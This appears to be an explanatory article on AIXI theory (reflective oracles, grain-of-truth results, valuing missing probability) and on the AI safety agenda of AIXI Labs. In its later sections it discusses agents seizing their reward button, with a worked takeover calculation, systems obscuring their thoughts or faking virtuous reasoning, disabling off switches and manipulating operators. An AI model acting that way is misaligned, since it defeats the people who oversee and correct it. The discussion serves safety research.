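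$$P(T(x)=1) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - P(T(x)=0)$$

The oracle answers yes if *p* is below *q* and no if *p* is above it. If *p* equals *q*, it may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a paradox. A standard construction gives a program access to its own code, so a program can query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. Now suppose the oracle answers yes with probability *r*, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If 1 − *r* were above one half, the rules would require *r* = 1, which makes 1 − *r* zero. If it were below one half, they would require *r* = 0, which makes 1 − *r* one. So *r* must be 1/2, and the program outputs 1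 exactly half the time.

The two limits on *q* also cover programs that might never produce an output. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever, *q* can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. The oracle splits the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so the two probabilities add up to 1 for every program.

The class consists of all strategies that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. From one player's point of view, the game and the other players together form an environment, and a program with the oracle can calculate that environment's probabilities as precisely as required. It can also find the best response. Approximate values alone wouldn't be enough for this, because no amount of precision reveals that two actions are exactly tied. So the player builds a program that outputs 1 with probability

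$$\tfrac12\big[V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big]$$

where *V*(α) and *V*(β) are the values of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Values of 0.7 and 0.4 give 0.65. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and picks α if the answer is yes. At an exact tie the answer may be random, but then either action will do.

The last step is to combine the whole class into one strategy ζ that is itself in the class. Writing 𝒫 for the class, Wyeth and colleagues proved that

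$$\exists\, \zeta \in \mathcal{P}\;\; \forall\, \pi \in \mathcal{P}\;\; \exists\, c > 0:\quad \zeta \ge c\,\pi$$

A player can therefore use ζ as its model of every opponent. ζ assigns at least some fixed share of probability to whichever strategy in the class an opponent follows, and the best response to ζ is also in the class. This is the grain of truth, so Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to any computable repeated game whose rules the players know.

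The result is odd in a game like matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium both players must choose at random, but a player who maximises expected reward never needs to randomise, and is willing to only if the two actions are exactly tied. Dean Foster and Peyton Young had argued in 2001 that tiny random changes to the payoffs would make exact ties vanishingly unlikely, so rational players would fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because their players' payoffs are computable, which rules out arbitrary random changes. The oracle's answers about programs that never finish also affect the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions tie exactly.

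A separate theorem covers players who don't know the game and don't know at first that anyone else is playing. Ordinary expected-reward maximisers may never explore, for much the same reason that a bad prior can trap AIXI, so these players use Thompson sampling. From time to time they draw one hypothesis at random, according to its current weight, and act for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, for any ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response goes to 1.

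These strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer without ever showing how close the latest guess is. For example, whether a program halts is limit-computable because another program can guess no while it runs and change to yes if it stops. To approximate a reflective oracle, a search starts with rough answers to the first few questions, checks that they are consistent so far, and then adds questions and precision. When a set of answers can't be extended, the search backtracks. There are only finitely many sets of rough answers at each stage, so every early answer eventually settles.

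This is better than anyone had shown for AIXI itself, but it still requires unlimited computing time. A bigger difficulty is the assumption that all players share one reflective oracle, since there are many such oracles and they can break ties and fill in missing probability differently. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The theorem shows that agents can hold consistent beliefs about one another, but not how separately built agents would come to use the same oracle.

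### What missing probability is worth

One item on Wyeth's list of open problems required a version of AIXI that could pursue goals other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines one by replacing the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history. But some hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the agent needs a way to value the rest.

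Suppose a hypothesis gives the next bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1 and 0.3 of being 0, with utilities of 10 and 4. The other 0.2 is missing. Its value depends on what we take it to mean:

| Reading of the missing 0.2 | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with utility 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 | 6.2 |
| Total ignorance, judged by the worst case | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 | 7.0 |
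| A defect, removed by scaling up | 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 4 | 7.75 |

The usual interpretation is that the interaction ends and the agent dies. Zero is only one possible utility for death. Someone who considers death much worse could assign it −100, which would lower the total to −13.8.

Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to read the gap as ignorance. The hypothesis then stands for every complete probability distribution that gives each outcome at least its stated share. They value it with the Choquet integral, a kind of average for incomplete probabilities. For a utility *u* that is never negative and a semimeasure ν, it is

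$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db = \min_{p}\int u\,dp$$

where *p* ranges over those complete distributions. In the example, the utility is certain to be at least 4, which contributes 4. It has a guaranteed probability of 0.5 of reaching 10, which contributes another 6 × 0.5 = 3. The total is again 7.

The paper's main theorem connects this to ordinary AIXI. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals AIXI's standard value:

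$$V^{\pi}_{\nu} = \oint \Big(\sum_t \gamma_t r_t\Big)\,d\nu^{\pi}$$

Here γ is the discount on rewards at turn *t*, and π is the agent's policy. The worst possible outcome after any history is zero reward forever. This gives the same total as dying immediately, so standard AIXI fits both readings.

With other rewards, the death and ignorance readings can favor different actions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards on the first turn are weighted by one half, and the weight halves on each turn after that. Under the death reading, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. The ignorance reading assumes the worst possible rewards after the interaction ends, but the lowest reward in this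 example is 1, so it counts a reward of 1 on every later turn. That raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3. The agent then prefers action 2, despite the risk of ending the interaction, because it assumes that rewards will continue afterward.

This is a serious drawback if missing probability tracks danger, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it does. Interpreting missing probability as death also causes a problem when all rewards are negative, because death, with utility 0, then becomes attractive. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found suicidal behaviour in such agents in 2016.

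The ignorance reading also has a mathematical advantage. If the utility function can be approximated from below and the far future matters less and less, the value of the best policy can also be approximated from below. Under the death reading, this can fail when rewards are negative. Without the condition on the far future, a best policy might not exist. For example, suppose the first press of a button gives a reward of 1 − 1/*t* at turn *t*, with no discounting. Waiting one more turn is always better, but an agent that always waits gets nothing.

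Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis "exploratory and not very deep". They admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and suggest that somebody might still find a principled way to scale up the probabilities. The definition lets designers specify goals other than reward, but it doesn't help them choose safe ones.

### Work that builds on the papers

Meulemans and Nasser work at Google, and Hutter is one of their co-authors. Meulemans and colleagues credit the two grain-of-truth papers with solving the problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. They extend the solution to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, as joint AIXI does. With a reflective oracle, the agents' hypotheses include a world containing such agents, so their predictions converge to the truth. An adversary no longer has to stand in for the agent's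 own choices.

They also studied how joint prediction lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence about other agents' choices. If two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, classical game theory recommends defection. An agent that reasons from this evidence can cooperate, because both copies do better when both cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues show that the universal distribution supports some of this reasoning, since a world of similar agents has a shorter description than a world of unrelated ones. Their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs. The equilibrium does not guarantee that those beliefs are right about actions the agent never tries.

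Their other addition is a new oracle, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which answers questions about the universal predictor's own forecasts. It leaves out missing probability, whereas a reflective oracle would distribute it arbitrarily. The drawbacks are that all agents must share the same starting weights and that each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action. They can therefore plan only a limited number of steps ahead, although that number can grow over time.

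Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is risky. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks one step ahead and relies on predictions of its own later behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to give it consistent beliefs about itself, but Meulemans and colleagues proved that with some choices of universal computer it still never learns to act optimally. They note that Wyeth had independently pointed to this failure, without a rigorous proof, in the post *Unbounded Embedded Agency*.

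The second follow-up concerns the copying rule that joint AIXI could fail to learn. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a fellowship paper from August that Wyeth co-mentored, Kusum (2026) proved that a universal predictor with a reflective oracle does learn the rule, whoever chooses the other bits. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, that hypothesis is in the predictor's hypothesis class, so it can outperform the predictor only by a limited amount. The ordinary universal distribution lacks this guarantee because its forecasts are generally too hard for its own hypotheses to compute.

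The theorem also covers rules that only restrict the next bit's probability to a range. Let *d* be the distance between the forecast and the permitted range at turn *t*, *K* the length of the rule's description in bits, and *C* a constant. Then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^{\,2}\Big] \le (K + C)\ln 2$$

If *K* and *C* total 100 bits, the forecast will miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,470 times on average over an infinite sequence. The result also covers rules that involve chance, a case Wyeth and Hutter had left open for joint AIXI. Kusum resolves that case only for the predictor with the oracle, and it remains open for the ordinary predictor.

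Kusum also proved that the predictor is well calibrated on every sequence. If it repeatedly forecasts a 1 with around 70% probability, about 70% of those bits will be 1s, even if an adversary chooses them. These results are about prediction, so an agent using the predictor would still have to explore enough to learn what its other actions do.

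## From doubts about language models to AIXI Labs

Wyeth's forecasts about language models changed a good deal while they were working with Hutter. In November 2024 they thought the models seemed to be plateauing, and in January 2025 they estimated that the models had lowered their own productivity by 1%. By mid-2025, Wyeth still put the chance of general AI within a few years below 50%, but high enough to change what they worked on. Wyeth has marked an essay they wrote on scaling (improving models by training larger ones on more data) as one they no longer endorse.

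In July 2026 AIXI Labs reported that Wyeth was "increasingly convinced that timelines may be quite short", meaning that superintelligence might arrive soon. This was partly because Wyeth's earlier view of what language models couldn't do had mostly led to poor predictions. Wyeth was therefore moving from curiosity-driven work on agent foundations to direct safety research, but continued to work on theory and in August posted an algorithm for mixing computable probability measures.

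### AIXI as a picture of language models

If language models might soon lead to superintelligence, a theory of ideal agents is more useful for safety when it also helps us understand language models. In *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, published in March 2026, Wyeth argued that AIXI does this. They warned that their career gives them a reason to judge the theory favorably.

The argument is about which parts of an agent researchers assume they can see or change. Wyeth thinks some approaches assume too much, for example that the agent's picture of the world is a neat causal diagram, while others focus on too much detail. Singular learning theory studies how the fine structure of a neural network develops in training, and Wyeth doubts that this will be enough to control what a network learns. Even someone who fully understood deep learning would still have to know which of many possible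 lessons they wanted the network to draw from its data.

AIXI consists of a predictor and a planner that uses the predictions to pursue reward. Its hypotheses about its environment are programs, and no general procedure can work out from a program's code what the program will do. Nobody could therefore reliably read AIXI's beliefs, even with access to its hypotheses. Any people in these programs would be represented somewhere in the code, without a label marking them as human.

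Wyeth thinks this picture has turned out fairly accurate. A language model first learns to predict text, and it gives explicit probabilities, although its workings are mostly unreadable. Developers then train it further with rewards. Wyeth admits that the picture fits this second stage less well, because that training produces a network that acts without a separate plan to inspect. AIXI may therefore lead researchers to expect to see more of a system's workings than they will.

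Wyeth wants safety researchers to have designs ready for features that engineers could plausibly build, such as an agent that only cares about the near future. He doesn't count a "human values" label inside the network among those features.

### Teaching an agent that can interfere with the lessons

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does. In May 2026 Wyeth argued in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* that the many failed proposals for alignment probably share one obstacle, which is that a competent learner can interfere with its own training.

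The essay starts from a solution that would work in principle, which is to scan a person's brain, run the scan on a computer, and let the copy pause the world whenever it wants to think. The copy would be smarter than the original in a useful sense and would share nearly all of the person's preferences. Wyeth makes an exception for preferences that depend on which of the two you are. But brain scanning is apparently decades behind AI, so a machine will instead have to learn a person's preferences without damaging them.

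Writing the goal down in advance doesn't look feasible, because nobody has a formula for a particular human being. Shortcuts can go wrong. For example, a machine that has to obey whoever uses a certain terminal could seize the terminal and give itself orders.

Most machine learning researchers would answer that nobody can write down a formula for a cat either, yet computers learn to recognise cats. Wyeth agrees, but points out that such learning is fragile. A cat detector trained on indoor phone pictures will probably do badly when used on a drone. Its engineers can tolerate this because they can see the failure, fix the training and try again.

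It is harder for a machine to learn human preferences than to learn to recognize cats. People want different things in different circumstances, so the machine has to act, see how they respond and adjust. That takes competence, and the machine may become competent before it has learned to care what people want. If so, it will have increasing influence over whether its engineers can try again.

A calculation shows why it might object. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.9 per turn for doing its job. It could instead spend 20 turns taking over the reward button, earning nothing, and then give itself 1 per turn. Over 1,000 turns, it would earn 900 from the job or 980 from the takeover. Threatening to punish the takeover afterwards doesn't help, because by then the agent controls the button.

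Wyeth thinks this incentive lasts as long as people can only reward behaviour. An agent that behaves well for its first thousand tasks still has the same reason to seize the button during the next one.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Textbook guarantees for reinforcement learning usually assume ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent can always get back to where it was. The agent can then try everything, because each mistake loses a limited amount of reward and the average loss shrinks towards zero over a long life. The assumption rules out traps, or situations that an agent can enter but never leave.

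A single trap is enough to break the guarantee. Imagine two doors that lock behind the agent. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later turn and the other to 0 forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. An agent that picks the left door with probability *p* can expect *p* per turn if the good door is on the left and 1 − *p* if it is on the right. Its result in the worse of the two worlds is

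$$\min(p,\;1-p)\;\le\;\tfrac12$$

The best choice in either world earns 1, so in at least one of them the agent loses half a point per turn on average, however long it runs. More computing power wouldn't help, because the agent needs to know something about the doors before it chooses.

People manage in a world full of traps because they start with useful knowledge. Pain keeps us away from sharp things, and disgust keeps us away from infections and poisons. Developers will also select AI systems for good instincts, but *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* argues that these will be instincts for surviving and being useful while people are in charge. Such instincts might not stop a system from destroying its off switch, even though that would be a trap for us.

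Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by giving the system richer feedback than a number. They might read its thoughts and correct them directly, or reward each step of its reasoning as well as the result. Wyeth doubts that the first method would keep working, because a misaligned system that understands its situation has a reason to make its thoughts harder to read. If researchers notice this in time, they can restart the training, but the next system may do the same.

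Wyeth is more uncertain about rewarding reasoning steps, and thinks agent foundations researchers, Wyeth included, may have dismissed it too quickly. Judging each thought separately removes the incentive to plan a takeover over many steps. But Wyeth doubts that anyone could train a powerful reasoner with this method alone. Developers would have to add rewards for results, and the system could then learn to produce virtuous-looking thoughts while cheating on the results.

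The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio proposes training a system only to predict. This seems safer to Wyeth, but a pure predictor is much less useful.

A commenter replied that alignment has several core problems, and the essay doesn't rule that out. Wyeth wanted an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety but didn't have one. The doors example shows that some prior knowledge is necessary, but not how much a machine would need to avoid interfering with its teachers.

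### Cautious agents

Michael Cohen, who has spent most of his career on the safety of AIXI-like agents, designs variants with less reason to interfere. One is BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), which he described with Badri Vellambi and Hutter in *Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* (2020). The paper starts from the problem that AIXI eventually stops doing its task and hijacks its reward.

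BoMAI maximizes only the reward within the current episode. With episodes of 50 turns, the job in the earlier example yields 45 and the takeover 30, so the agent does its job. The takeover only becomes worthwhile in episodes longer than 200 turns. Short episodes alone don't prevent a takeover, though, because one that needed only 3 turns would yield 47.

To deal with this, BoMAI works with a human operator in a sealed room, the box, and opening the door ends the episode. Any scheme that requires changing the outside world would therefore produce reward too late to affect the agent's choices. Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, BoMAI eventually has no goals outside the room and solves tasks at least as well as humans do. But it could still manipulate the operator inside, and the proof applies only in the limit, after the agent has learned enough.

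Pessimism is another kind of caution. Suppose a familiar action is sure to give a reward of 0.8. An unfamiliar one gives 1 according to hypotheses with 0.95 of the weight, and 0 according to the rest:

| | Familiar action | Unfamiliar action |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the hypotheses | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Worst case among them | 0.8 | 0 |

Unlike AIXI, which goes by the average and tries the new action, a pessimistic agent goes by the worst case and leaves it alone. Such an agent would learn very little by itself, so it sometimes hands control to a human mentor and watches what happens. Cohen and Hutter proved in 2020 that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause anything unprecedented, and that in the long run it does at least as well as its mentor. This helps with traps because the designers don't have to list them in advance.

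The drawback is that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Disasters the mentor caused also count as precedents. *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* suggests more should be possible, since people grow up to be nice without deferring to someone all their lives.

For now, Wyeth is sceptical of giving a machine the right values directly. They think the most promising route is a system that does limited damage while it keeps asking what people want. Results about AIXI hold for real systems only roughly, if at all, and Wyeth expects approximation to weaken a guarantee about limited damage less than one about exact values. *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* suggests building pessimism into a neural network by detecting situations unlike the training data, perhaps with a mixture of expert models. This is a suggestion for an experiment, and the proofs don't cover it.

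### The organisation

AIXI Labs grew out of this programme. Its core team consists of Wyeth, Hutter and the founding research scientist Aram Ebtekar, who studies whether algorithmic information theory deserves its status as an ideal. The name AIXI now also stands for "AI X-risk Initiative", where X-risk means existential risk, such as human extinction.

The first aim is to strengthen the technical case that superintelligence would be an existential risk. AIXI Labs thinks this matters most if alignment is very hard and scientists can discover that it is. Ordinary research would then eventually justify a pause in AI development, and the lab hopes to justify one sooner. It plans to prove limits on what safety methods can achieve, deliberately train misaligned models to study them, and attack other people's safety proposals, but it doesn't intend to lobby.

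An organisation that sets out to strengthen one side of an argument may be biased towards finding evidence for that side. The lab promises to publish contrary results, and explains in a footnote why it still expects the case to get stronger. If its members expected their own estimate of the risk to rise, they should raise it now, but they can consistently expect a risk they already believe in to become clearer to other scientists.

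The second aim is to build mitigations, inspired mostly by Cohen's work, and persuade the leading AI companies to use them. AIXI Labs considers success plausible only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. A failed mitigation could still help with the first aim, because breaking it may let the researchers demonstrate subtler dangers than they otherwise could.

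Both aims require experiments, but the founders are mainly theorists. AIXI Labs advertised a job paying £120,000 to £160,000 a year for someone to build its experimental work almost from scratch. The experiments would test agents based on language models for deception and power-seeking under realistic conditions, then check whether the proposed mitigations reduce these behaviours.

The money comes from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also funds Wyeth. The lab's concerns fit the Alignment Project well. AISI's *Learning Theory*, one of the project's research agendas, lists badly specified rewards and breakdowns in human oversight among the ways learning can fail.

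The lab also continues the community building that Wyeth and Hutter began with their website in 2025. The site still lists regular research meetings. In April 2026 Wyeth helped announce a third symposium on algorithmic information theory and machine learning, this time about safety applications. When the lab launched, it was organising a symposium at Oxford.

Four fellows were working with the lab by then. Gabriel Leuenberger and Yegon Kim were the lab's own fellows, while Mikhail Mironov and Damini Kusum came through the PIBBSS fellowship. The lab now takes fellows every quarter and pays them roughly £5,000 to £10,000, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board. It planned to shift towards experiments starting with the next round.

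### Do powerful agents converge towards AIXI?

AIXI Labs was founded on the claim that agents which keep learning from rewards over long periods converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. The lab admits that this claim needs to be made more rigorous. Its open questions include how an agent with limited computing power favours simple explanations, and how an embedded agent should reason about itself while it improves.

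A commenter on the announcement thought somebody could probably define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems that companies train are such a series.

Wyeth had defended the practical version that March, in a reply under *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*. He argued that rewards account for a growing share of AI systems' abilities. Companies want systems that work for weeks and learn as they work, which would probably involve many updates from rewards during a single task. A capable system could tell from these updates how well it was doing, and its developers might also show it the rewards. It would then be in much the same position as AIXI.

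Wyeth described three ways the system might not care about the rewards. Deployment could change how rewards affect it, so that whatever it pursued in training no longer makes sense. It could think about its own nature, perhaps realise that rewards are just part of physics, and lose interest. Or it could have wanted something else all along, which coincided with reward in training but stopped doing so when the year changed or it received a strange prompt.

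After talking to Cohen, Wyeth worried less about the last two. A powerful system will have pursued reward through many tasks and several changes of setting. Wyeth asked why a new date would break its goal without also breaking its abilities.

A fairly good answer to that is that training penalises a loss of ability whatever the system's goal, but can't distinguish a system that pursues reward from one whose other goal has always led to the same behaviour. So abilities may generalise more reliably than goals. Wyeth was unsure about this too, and doesn't find the alternative comforting, since a system that pursues something stranger than reward could be just as dangerous.

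Wyeth's fallback, which they call the "modest stance", is that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This is easier to defend because it doesn't require real systems to become AIXI, but it also gives less reason to expect the lab's conclusions to carry over to future systems. The lab hopes they will because its model is so general, but that depends on how much those systems resemble the model. Another commenter suggested using AIXI as a baseline to measure when trained agents behave like it. That would test the founding claim directly, but the lab's announcement contained no such measurements.

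### Reward as a signal

The commenter who split the claim also objected, more fundamentally, that AIXI's formula treats the reward as the goal. Someone who rewards a robot for tidying a room wants a tidy room, and the reward is a message about that. In 2022 Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne had argued that sufficiently advanced agents would probably interfere with their rewards. The commenter found this unsurprising for learners whose mathematics never required the reward to be a message about anything.

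Developers do need the reward to convey what they want, so they first train a model on text, which may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise. Then they reward it over short episodes that people can judge, through a channel that is fairly hard to tamper with. The commenter expects companies to keep using this approach because it works, and to move to longer tasks only if rewards still convey what developers want.

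On this view, the right model is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to help a person whose goals it has to work out. The commenter would find the AIXI picture more convincing if someone could describe a series of agents that get better at assistance until one suddenly stops responding to the person's signals.

Nobody from AIXI Labs answered this under the announcement, but Wyeth had already criticised assistance games in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*. Assistance games seem to work if the machine never loses track of who the person is, and if the person is either perfectly rational or irrational only in ways the designers can specify. Wyeth considers this hopeless, and also argues that training on longer and more varied tasks strongly favours planning for reward. The commenter better describes how companies train models today, so a good deal depends on whether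 rewards remain a clear message when a task lasts for weeks.

### Could the work speed up AI?

Another commenter called the project "a bit precarious" and asked what the lab would do if it discovered how to make such agents more capable. The lab replied by distinguishing variants of AIXI, which are theoretical, from approximations, which aren't on its agenda. The commenter pointed out that anything running on a real computer has to be an approximation. The lab conceded this, but said it wouldn't encourage anyone to make language models more like AIXI and would, if anything, argue against it.

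A longer reply called language models the best known approximation of AIXI and said the lab wanted only a theory of what the models do. It granted that the worry had some basis. Some people would say that researchers who had thought hard about AIXI or agent foundations played key roles at the companies that scaled up AI, and a startup called Q Labs wants to build AIXI outright. But engineers usually make systems more capable before anyone can explain why, and the reply argued that only useless alignment research is completely free of this risk.

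AIXI Labs also defends open publication, arguing that superintelligence will probably arrive before the lab's theory could speed anything up. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. The lab's argument is reasonable for slow theoretical work, but it fits awkwardly with the second aim. The mitigations are supposed to succeed if superintelligence takes longer to arrive, which would also give other people longer to use what the lab publishes.

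At the end of the longer reply, its author said they had come to think that cooperation between people might matter even more than technical alignment. Cooperation could let people pause AI or agree to deploy only aligned systems, while a method for making AI obedient could become a weapon if people didn't cooperate.
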